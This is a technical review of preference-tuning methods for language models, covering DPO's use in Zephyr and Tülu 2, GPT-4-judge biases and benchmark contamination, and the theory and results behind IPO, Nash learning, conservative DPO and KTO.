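The Zephyr paper describes the improvement from DPO as large on both benchmarks. But the AlpacaEval gain is 0.4 points, and the stated uncertainty of each score is about 1.2. Lambert puts the variation in MT-Bench scores at up to about 0.5, so the gain of 0.36 there isn't conclusive either. The final model, with three epochs of DPO, scored 0.7 above the supervised one on MT-Bench. This is better evidence, although the team selected that model from a grid of runs by the same score. The second row shows that imitating the best responses made the model worse, so any benefit from UltraFeedback had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

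After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Yet further epochs did not lower its benchmark scores unless the supervised stage had lasted more than one epoch.

### Tülu 2

Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether their method would work on much larger models. A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), at Ai2 and the University of Washington, tested this in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on 326,154 examples, some written by people and some generated by models, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. According to Interconnects, their first attempt at 70 billion parameters worked. It took about seven days on 512 Google TPU v3 cores.

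In the following table, each cell gives the score before and after DPO:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of seven benchmarks, without MT-Bench | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

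The MT-Bench score of 7.89 was the highest of any open-weight model at the time. Ivison and colleagues concluded that DPO improves open-ended responses without degrading a model's capabilities, which is roughly right for their English-language tests. But the largest model's multilingual score fell by a third, enough to lower its overall average. The researchers suspected that DPO on mostly English data had moved the model further from other languages, and suggested adding multilingual data. DPO also made the answers longer, by about 40% at 70 billion parameters.

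### GPT-4 as both rater and judge

The largest gains in these experiments are on benchmarks scored by GPT-4, which had also rated the training data. A model that learns GPT-4's preferences will do well on such a benchmark whether or not people prefer its answers. Tunstall and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their study, since GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and models trained on its output. Interconnects suggests that the overlap may be a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

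Several results give reason to distrust the AlpacaEval scores in particular. Tülu 2 70B won 95.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 91.2%. But on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, Tülu 2 70B solved only 71.5% and GPT-4 solved 95%. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 by 11 points but did not raise its MT-Bench score, although GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. Zephyr's AlpacaEval score was 90.6% in Hugging Face's paper and 86.3% in Ai2's. Ai2 used a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, which may account for the difference.

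TruthfulQA's questions were among the UltraFeedback prompts, so Zephyr had trained on them before its developers reported that it had the best TruthfulQA score of any 7-billion-parameter model in their comparison. Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of comparisons with models trained on UltraFeedback.

Still, the improvement showed up in human judgments as well as GPT-4's. Cui and colleagues had trained a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with PPO, and had both GPT-4 and people judge 266 comparisons between it and OpenAI models. It won 67% of the time according to GPT-4 and 64% according to people. The judges differed much more on some sets of prompts. On prompts from UltraChat, it won 61% of the time according to GPT-4 and 46% according to people, while on Evol-Instruct people rated it more favorably than GPT-4 did. The test didn't include Zephyr or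 Tülu 2, but the model was trained on the same preference data.

### Why developers adopted DPO

DPO has a short loss function and needs no sampling during training, so it was easy to add to software that developers already used, and a team that could run supervised fine-tuning could also run DPO. The Zephyr team used the implementation in Hugging Face's TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) library. They published their code, instructions and the processed UltraFeedback pairs, so anyone with access to 16 GPUs for an afternoon could repeat the preference stage.

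Convenience is a reason to choose DPO, but it doesn't explain why the resulting models were good. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (Interconnects, December 2023), Lambert argued that Zephyr and Tülu 2 succeeded because of data and hyperparameter search, not the optimizer. He thought it was partly chance that the first models to break through had used DPO.

Other results from 2023 support him. When Cui and colleagues applied PPO to their 13-billion-parameter model, its average win rate over three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. They also tried improving its answers without changing its weights, by having it write 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and using a reward model to pick the best. This raised its win rate from 76.5% to 91.5%, slightly above Zephyr's. The reward model had also been trained on three older datasets, so the gain can't be credited to UltraFeedback alone. Xwin-LM 70B,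 which was trained with PPO, scored about the same as the largest Tülu 2 model on AlpacaEval but lower on MT-Bench.

So good results did not depend on DPO, but this doesn't show that the optimizer makes no difference, because these models also differed in their base models and data. Lambert called most of the early evidence inconclusive and asked for direct comparisons with shared code. His argument also leaves out that DPO's simplicity may have mattered mainly indirectly, by letting small teams find hyperparameters that worked. That search requires many runs, and DPO runs of a few hours are much easier to repeat than PPO runs.

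### Starling and HelpSteer

Starling-7B, a Berkeley project from the same months, used online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Its developers started from an existing chat model, OpenChat 3.5, trained a reward model, and then applied a method called Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment. Starling-7B scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, higher than every model at the time except GPT-4. In a statement quoted by Interconnects, the developers said that a preliminary experiment with DPO had brought no significant improvement over OpenChat 3.5.

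The Starling developers offered a likely explanation, which is that OpenChat 3.5 had already gone through a different kind of offline training on preferences, so more offline training may have had little to add. If so, the result suggests that online training can improve a model further after offline training. It does not show that DPO is inferior on a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning, like those that Hugging Face and Ai2 started from. The Starling developers expected future pipelines to use offline training first, then online training.

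NVIDIA's comparison was closer to a controlled experiment. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations, which gave an MT-Bench score of 6.29. PPO on Anthropic's preference data raised this to 7.21, and DPO on the same data raised it to 6.94. DPO on Open Assistant's preferences reached 6.98. NVIDIA's own method, SteerLM, which trains a model to write responses that match requested scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, scored highest at 7.54. But only SteerLM used the new HelpSteer data, so its lead is weak evidence that the method itself is better.

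Lambert objected that NVIDIA's learning rate for DPO, 9 × 10⁻⁶, was high compared with more successful experiments, and it was 18 times Zephyr's. The gap of 0.27 between PPO and DPO is also within the variation of up to 0.5 that he reports for MT-Bench. Another reason for caution is that the PPO model had beaten Llama 2-Chat by 0.35 on MT-Bench, but won only 50.8% of comparisons with it when 12 volunteers ranked the answers in NVIDIA's human evaluation. That evaluation did not include the DPO models.

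By their figures, the PPO run required about five times as much computation as SteerLM, while DPO required about the same amount as SteerLM. A developer could reasonably have chosen DPO to save computation, even if PPO had a small advantage in quality.

### What spread along with the loss

Developers who copied the Zephyr recipe usually copied its data too. Ai2 used the same prompts, responses and GPT-4 ratings. Argilla, a data-labeling company, trained a Zephyr variant called Notus on a corrected version of UltraFeedback. It also released a version of the dataset that combined the scores slightly differently, and Ai2 released one without the TruthfulQA prompts. These changes fixed errors, but they were all edits to the same collection of responses and ratings.

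Neither the papers on these models nor Lambert's reviews of the field give a count of the models or datasets that descend from UltraFeedback, so this section relies on these examples instead of a total. In April 2024, Lambert listed UltraFeedback as one of the three main preference datasets for open research, along with Anthropic's and Nectar, which the Starling group had introduced. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Nectar as containing seven responses to each prompt, written by various models and ranked by GPT-4. Starling differed from Zephyr in its optimizer and in the form of its feedback, but GPT-4 provided the labels for both.

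Zephyr and Tülu 2 behaved differently in some respects despite sharing preference data. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to elicit hateful text, Zephyr gave toxic responses 64% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 did so 0.5% of the time after DPO on the same dataset with nearly the same settings. Interconnects attributes the difference to the supervised stage, because Hugging Face had removed refusals and similar replies from Zephyr's data. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval were also almost twice as long as the Tülu 2 model's. But Lambert reports that DPO hurt both models' performance on TydiQA, a multilingual benchmark, so the shared recipe may have caused at least one weakness in both.

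Human raters could replace GPT-4 as the judge, but they were expensive. Wang and colleagues avoided GPT-4's labels because its biases as an annotator were poorly understood, and because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. They commissioned ratings from about 200 people in the United States through Scale AI, one of the vendors OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. After quality checks, they had 37,120 rated responses, about a seventh as many as GPT-4 had rated for UltraFeedback.

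## October 2023: IPO and the Bradley-Terry assumption

In October 2023, the month Hugging Face released Zephyr, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind circulated a theoretical critique of DPO, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argued that the 2022 pipeline relies on two approximations. It replaces comparisons between responses with a score for each response, and it assumes a reward model can accurately score responses unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still converts comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry formula. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), doesn't use that formula.

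### ΨPO, a general objective

Azar and colleagues define their objective directly in terms of people's choices. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from. The objective, called ΨPO, is to maximize:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ

The model in training earns reward by beating responses like those in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and it sets how much each level of preference is worth. The KL penalty is the usual one, so the best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

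π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ from μ

Ψ can be the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, p(y ≻ y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), and applying Ψ undoes σ and leaves r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the policy. ΨPO with this Ψ therefore has the same optimum as PPO-style training and DPO.

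Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Moving a preference from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to Ψ, while moving it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. IPO avoids this by using the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives every percentage point the same weight. g(y) is then the average win rate of y against responses from μ.

Suppose there are only two possible responses to a prompt, which the reference model produces equally often and which appear equally often in the comparisons. DPO's optimal log-odds between them are log(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the share of people who prefer the more popular one. For IPO, one needs the average win rates. If p is 80%, the more popular response wins 80% of the time against the other and, by convention, 50% against itself, which averages to 65%. The other response averages 35%. The difference of 0.3, divided by β, gives the log-odds. At β =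 0.1, the results are:

| Share who prefer the more popular response | Optimal log-odds, DPO | Optimal log-odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

If a fifth of people prefer a response, the model produces it about once in a million times at log-odds of 14 and about 5% of the time at log-odds of 3. In the last row, DPO's optimum is infinite for any β, so a stronger KL penalty has no effect on it. IPO's optimum falls to 0.05 if β is 10.

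### How IPO limits overfitting

Preferences look unanimous in datasets that record a single verdict on each pair, even if people rarely all agree. If 80% of people would choose the first response and a developer asks one person, the observed rate is either 100% or 0%. DPO fits that verdict best by making the gap between the two responses' scores infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older pipeline suffered less because reward models are usually regularized and underfit their data, which keeps scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

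IPO's loss sets a finite target instead. Let h be the gap between the two log ratios of a pair:

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

In theory, h should equal the difference between the two average win rates, divided by β. Nobody observes those rates, but Azar and colleagues proved that individual preference judgments can replace them without changing the optimum. Each pair counts twice, once in the order chosen–rejected with a target of 1/β and once in reverse with a target of 0. The value of h that best fits both targets is 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1.

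This fixed target is consistent with the table. If 80% of the verdicts on a pair go one way and 20% the other, the average loss is 0.8(h − 5)² + 0.2(h + 5)², which is lowest at h = 3. A single verdict pulls h toward 5 or −5, so one unusual labeler can still mislead the model, but only by a limited amount.

The earlier pair, with log ratios of +2 and −3, has a gap of 5. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero at that gap and rises if the gap widens. DPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.38, about three-quarters of its starting weight, and continues to push the two responses apart.

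Azar and colleagues tested both losses on problems with three possible responses and no prompt. In one, the dataset contained three verdicts: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had settled on always producing a, at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. (The dataset printed for that experiment contains only a and b, each beating the other once. Neither loss depends on a response that appears in no pair, so this is presumably a misprint.)

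These experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models, which Azar and colleagues left to future work. A real DPO run never reaches an infinite gap, because the weight on a pair shrinks as the gap grows and developers stop after a few epochs. Zephyr's benchmark scores held up even after the model had fit nearly all its training pairs.

IPO's protection is also limited. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference model. The chosen response can therefore become less probable during training, as it can under DPO.

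A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that if the reference model favors the rejected response by log-odds of more than 1/(2β), a model with zero IPO loss still favors it. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one, which is a small ratio for texts of several hundred tokens.

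### IPO still gives each response one number

Like DPO, IPO uses preference pairs, a reference model and one number per response, but the number has a different meaning. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note that a squared loss such as IPO's recovers each response's average win rate whatever people's preferences look like, whereas DPO's logistic loss recovers true scores only if Bradley-Terry holds. IPO therefore doesn't need to assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, but average win rates, like Bradley-Terry scores, cannot represent cyclic preferences.

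The group with circular preferences described earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 73% to 27%. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, each response has an average win rate of 50%, so IPO leaves the reference model unchanged. DPO does too, because the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal. Both methods fail to capture the cycle because they use one number per response. The three differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

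Uneven data makes this worse. Suppose half of the responses in the dataset are B and a quarter each are A and C. A's wins over B now count for more, so its average win rate rises to 55.75%, while C's falls to 44.25%. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the IPO optimum produces A about three times as often as C, although 73% of people prefer C to A.

When every pair of responses is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores and average win rates rank the responses in the same order, because each response's predicted number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number, and a higher score means more predicted wins. Moving from DPO to IPO then changes how strongly the model favors the better responses, but not which ones it favors.

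This makes one of Azar and colleagues' results puzzling. They constructed four responses in which y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time but loses to y₃ and y₄. They report that at β = 0.1, IPO settled on y₄ and DPO on y₁, because the 99% preference skewed DPO's fit. But if all pairs are equally common, y₄'s average win rate is 69% and y₁'s is 50%, so DPO's exact optimum also favors y₄. The reported difference must come from something else, such as uneven sampling or incomplete training.

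### When Bradley-Terry fits the data

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. It must be possible to assign each response a positive number so that, for every pair in the data, the odds of one response beating the other equal the ratio of their numbers. Multiplying the odds around any cycle must then give 1. In the example of A, B and C, the odds at each step are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and their product is about 20, so the condition fails.

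The condition holds if the data-generating process draws the winning and losing responses to each prompt independently. A developer can arrange this by using one model to write good responses and another to write bad ones. The best score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers.

When the condition fails, fitting Bradley-Terry gives the closest approximation the formula allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues' result therefore means that the scores depend on which responses are compared, as IPO's average win rates do.

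Most preference datasets can't reveal a cycle. The Zephyr team used one pair per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three pairs. UltraFeedback's ratings couldn't contain a cycle either, because GPT-4 gave each response numerical scores, and average scores can always be ranked. For data like this, the practical objection to Bradley-Terry is Azar and colleagues' point about verdicts that look certain.

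Sun and colleagues defend the formula on different grounds. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained with it can learn to predict preferences accurately even though each response appears in only one comparison. But they argue that the formula isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and an ordinary classifier can be trained to do that. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several responses, but the optimum under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. DPO and IPO can agree on the order and still lead to very different policies, as the table above shows.

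A low loss doesn't guarantee even that the model ranks two responses in the right order. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider pairs of responses so similar that a model gives them almost equal scores. On such a pair, the loss is close to its lowest achievable value even if the order is wrong. They show that requiring a minimum gap between the scores restores the guarantee, and they analyze IPO as a squared loss with a margin of this kind. They object that a uniform margin also forces the model to separate near-synonyms, which creates differences where none exist.

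### Nash learning gives up the single score

Representing a cycle requires a model that looks at two responses together. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed this in December 2023. The team, also at Google DeepMind, included all seven of IPO's authors. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

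π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For A, B and C, this policy produces each response a third of the time, since a policy that always produced A would lose 73% of the time to one that always produced C. If the preference model is accurate, this solution doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the dataset, whereas IPO's does.

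Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium also reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, each of three groups has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent: the first prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the first group is 30% of the population and the others are 35% each, y₁ scores slightly higher than the other two, and a policy that only maximizes reward produces y₁ every time. The equilibrium gives 35% to y₁, 35% to y₂ and 30% to y₃. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, the reward-maximizing policy switches to y₂, while the equilibrium changes only a little.

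The contrast is less sharp with the KL penalty restored. With β = 0.1, a uniform reference model and even data, IPO would produce the three responses about 36%, 31% and 33% of the time. That is also close to uniform, but it favors y₁ over y₂ even though most people with a preference between them choose y₂.

The Nash approach gives up much of DPO's simplification, since it needs a separate preference model and fresh samples throughout training. In the main algorithm, Nash-MD, the model in training writes one response to each prompt, and a mixture of the current and initial models writes another. The preference model compares the two, and the result is the reward for a reinforcement learning update. The method still combines all labelers' preferences into one probability for each pair of responses.

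IPO is closer to this approach than it appears from its offline loss, which optimizes against a fixed opponent, the distribution that supplied the data. If the opponent is instead the current model, and training uses newly sampled pairs, IPO approximates the Nash equilibrium through self-play. Sampling new pairs thus changes what IPO can learn more than replacing DPO's loss with IPO's did. Munos and colleagues describe self-play as a particular case of Nash-MD, so *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, somewhat overstates the connection when it calls online IPO and Nash-MD equivalent.

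### DPO, IPO and conservative DPO in practice

Interconnects recorded day by day how a debate about DPO revived on Twitter in late November 2023. It started again on November 21 with a different complaint, from the professor Raj Ammanabrolu, that DPO lacks exploration and reward. IPO was a topic as well, and Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, answered its criticisms on November 24 with a one-page note on modifications that would strengthen DPO's regularization. One such modification, conservative DPO, assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong:

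loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

Conservative DPO's loss is lowest at h = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β, where ε is the assumed share of wrong labels. With ε = 10% and β = 0.1, this is about 22, compared with 5 for IPO and infinity for ordinary DPO. Matching IPO's target of 5 at the same β would require assuming that 38% of the labels are wrong. Conservative DPO therefore makes the gap finite while keeping the Bradley-Terry formula, so the overfitting that Azar and colleagues identified is not by itself a reason to abandon the formula.

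On December 1, Archit Sharma, another of DPO's authors, posted win rates for DPO, IPO and conservative DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which were pretty similar according to Interconnects. The next day, Mitchell added results in which responses got shorter, contrary to what people had expected of these methods. These were social media posts by authors of the method under criticism, so they count for less than a published study. By then, though, Hugging Face's TRL library and the original DPO code included IPO, so others could run the same comparison.

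Tang and colleagues offered an explanation for the similarity in February 2024, and six of IPO's seven authors were among them. They showed that DPO, IPO and the older SLiC method all apply a standard classification loss to the same quantity, βh:

| Method | Loss on βh | Once the gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−βh)), logistic | It keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| IPO | (βh − 1)², squared | The loss pulls it back |
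| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh), hinge | Training leaves it alone |

Tang and colleagues' β for IPO is twice that of Azar and colleagues, and they left out SLiC's supervised term. Textbooks contain many other losses of this type, three of which they turned into new preference methods. Close to the reference model, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with a different β. DPO, for instance, behaves like IPO with half of DPO's β. The methods differ mainly when a model has moved far from the reference model, which a developer can prevent with a larger β or a shorter training run.

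Tang and colleagues showed that these losses penalize movement away from the reference model on the responses in the dataset, whereas a KL penalty applies to responses that the model currently produces. In their summarization runs, the KL divergence varied about ten times as much as the penalty on the dataset, even where the two were well correlated. IPO's tighter control of the gap therefore does not guarantee that the model as a whole stays close to its reference.

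They compared six losses on summarization, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, and trained models with each for 20,000 steps at a range of β values. Every loss showed over-optimization, with the win rate rising and then falling as the model moved away from its starting point. The win rates peaked at similar levels and at similar distances from that point. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while most of the others did best nearer 10. In a second test, the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally, and β mattered more than the choice of loss.

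IPO's loss also doesn't correct for biased data. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO and IPO with a method that trains the policy to match a separate reward model's scores. All three performed similarly on unbiased preference data, but DPO and IPO did significantly worse than the third method on biased data.

There is little sign that IPO spread beyond research and software libraries. Interconnects covered its addition to TRL but named no released model trained with it. Zephyr and Tülu 2, the models Lambert credits with opening up post-training research that autumn, both used DPO. Some lesser-known models may well have used IPO, but neither account identifies a widely used one.

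## February 2024: KTO and the need for paired comparisons

DPO and IPO both learn from two responses to the same prompt, but people who use a chatbot usually see only one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), for example, describes how visitors to the public website of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 could rate single messages with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. DPO cannot use such a rating, because the term Z(x) does not cancel without a second response.

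Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues at Stanford and the company Contextual AI proposed it in *KTO* in February 2024. In the company's launch post, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh wrote that every company has suitable data, since it can mark a customer conversation as good if it ended in a sale and as bad if it didn't.

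### Gains, losses and a reference point

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, such as what they already have, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. With z for the outcome and z₀ for the reference point, the value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 is:

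v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. For that person, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129. Leaving aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, this person would accept a coin toss that might lose $100 only if it offered a gain of at least about $251.

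In KTO, the outcome is a response's log ratio, the quantity from which DPO computes its implicit reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. They also split λ into one weight for good (desirable) responses, λ_D, and one for bad (undesirable) responses, λ_U. The loss on a single response is:

s = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − z₀

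good response: loss = λ_D · (1 − σ(βs))

bad response: loss = λ_U · (1 − σ(−βs))

KTO's link to prospect theory is loose. Its weights for good and bad responses are both 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the good responses together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that heavier penalties for bad responses may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text. They concede that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money.

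### How KTO does without a second response

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average log ratio of the trained model's own responses to the prompt. For a policy that is optimal under some reward, β times a response's log ratio equals its reward minus β log Z(x), and β times the average log ratio equals the average reward minus the same term. Subtracting the second from the first cancels Z(x), as subtracting the rejected response's log ratio does in DPO. βs is therefore the response's reward minus the average reward of the model's own responses to that prompt.

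Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model during training, the slow step that DPO had eliminated. KTO instead estimates it from the current batch. It matches each prompt with the response to the next prompt, computes the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and averages them, using zero if the average is negative. If a batch of four gives log ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the average is 1, so z₀ = 1 for all four examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't pair prompts with their own responses because people had often picked those responses for being unusually good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Because it is one number for several prompts, it also removes Z(x) only approximately.

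Now take a good response with a log ratio of +2 and a bad response to some other prompt with a log ratio of −3. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 1 and both weights at 1:

| | s | βs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.1 | 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475 |
| Bad response | −3 − 1 = −4 | −0.4 | 1 − σ(0.4) = 0.401 |

If training raises the good response's log ratio to 4 and z₀ stays at 1, the loss on that response falls to 0.426. If the model has instead made text in general more probable, so that z₀ rises to 3, the loss is still 0.475. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes a response good. But they treat z₀ as a constant when they compute the gradient, so the gradient has no term for keeping z₀ low, and z₀ affects only how much weight each example gets.

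That strength is proportional to σ(βs) · (1 − σ(βs)), which is 0.25 at the reference point and approaches zero in both directions. A good response with βs = −3 therefore has a weight of only 0.045, whereas a pair that the model misranks by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.95 under DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a benefit of KTO because a good response with such a low probability under the model may be mislabeled. But KTO may also ignore examples that are correct and hard to learn.

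### Human-aware losses and dummy rewards

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the family if it takes a response's log ratio (possibly rescaled), subtracts the average for some set of reference responses, and passes the result through a value function that never decreases. DPO qualifies, with the rejected response as the only reference response. They prove that PPO's clipped loss qualifies too. SLiC does not, and neither does conditional fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good and bad responses after different control tokens. Both losses can change even when the trained and reference models are identical, which the definition rules out.

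To test whether it matters that a loss is human-aware, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The data combined Anthropic's preference data, Open Assistant and Stanford Human Preferences, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those used as targets in supervised fine-tuning. The two human-aware losses, DPO and a variant of PPO, did at least as well as the other two methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because the four methods differ in many ways, the comparison can't show that the shared property was responsible, as Ethayarajh and colleagues largely admit.

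The PPO variant gave the more surprising result. It was offline, so the model never generated a response during training, and it used no reward model. Every chosen response received a reward of +1 and every rejected response a reward of −1. These dummy rewards matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where DPO was clearly better. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that a good/bad signal might be enough if the loss had the right shape. However, most of the ties come from models of up to 7 billion parameters, where preference training of any kind brought almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

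### KTO against DPO

On the same seven models, KTO was competitive with DPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO alone produced much longer responses and sometimes invented further turns of the conversation. The Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO.

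The largest difference came from UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr's supervised model and trained it for one epoch with each method. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
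| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

The fourth row shows a KTO run trained on only one response from each pair, which halved the data and removed every direct comparison. The model still scored 10 points above DPO on GSM8K. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions, with a standard error of about 3.5 points on each score. Sampling error of that size could explain the gap between the two KTO runs, but not the gap between DPO and KTO.

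The version in the last row also learns from single responses, but its value function has the same curve as DPO's, so badly fitted examples keep a large weight. It loses 11 points of the 13.5-point gain. The advantage over DPO in this experiment therefore seems to come mostly from the shape of the loss, in particular from ignoring the examples that the model gets most wrong, and not from dropping the pairs.

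In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing shares of the good responses before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama. With 90% of them removed, there were ten bad responses for every good one, and most of the bad ones no longer had a better response to be paired with. They compensated by raising λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete data.

They also trained Mistral 7B on the Open Assistant dataset. GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to the dataset's own 60.0% of the time after DPO and 65.2% after KTO. When they kept only one response per prompt, which left 28% of the data, KTO scored 63.1%. The uncertainty intervals for these figures overlap. The gap was wider with human judges, who preferred the model's responses 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% after DPO, in 214 comparisons for each method. All these results come from KTO's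 developers, and independent comparisons came later.

### Two theoretical explanations

Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected KTO to learn less from each label and to make up for it with more data. They offer two theorems to explain why it did well even on the same data.

According to the first, a model can fit people's preferences perfectly without capturing how much they value the responses. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, it predicts the same choices for scores of 5 and 4 as for −4 and −5. A preference pair therefore doesn't show whether both responses are well above the reference point or well below it.

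The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when all the scores for a prompt shift together. That is a substantial assumption, since the family of losses defines its reference point as an average of rewards, which would shift with the scores. The theorem also explains little about the experiments, because splitting a pair into one good and one bad response gives exactly the information that was in the pair, even when both responses were bad.

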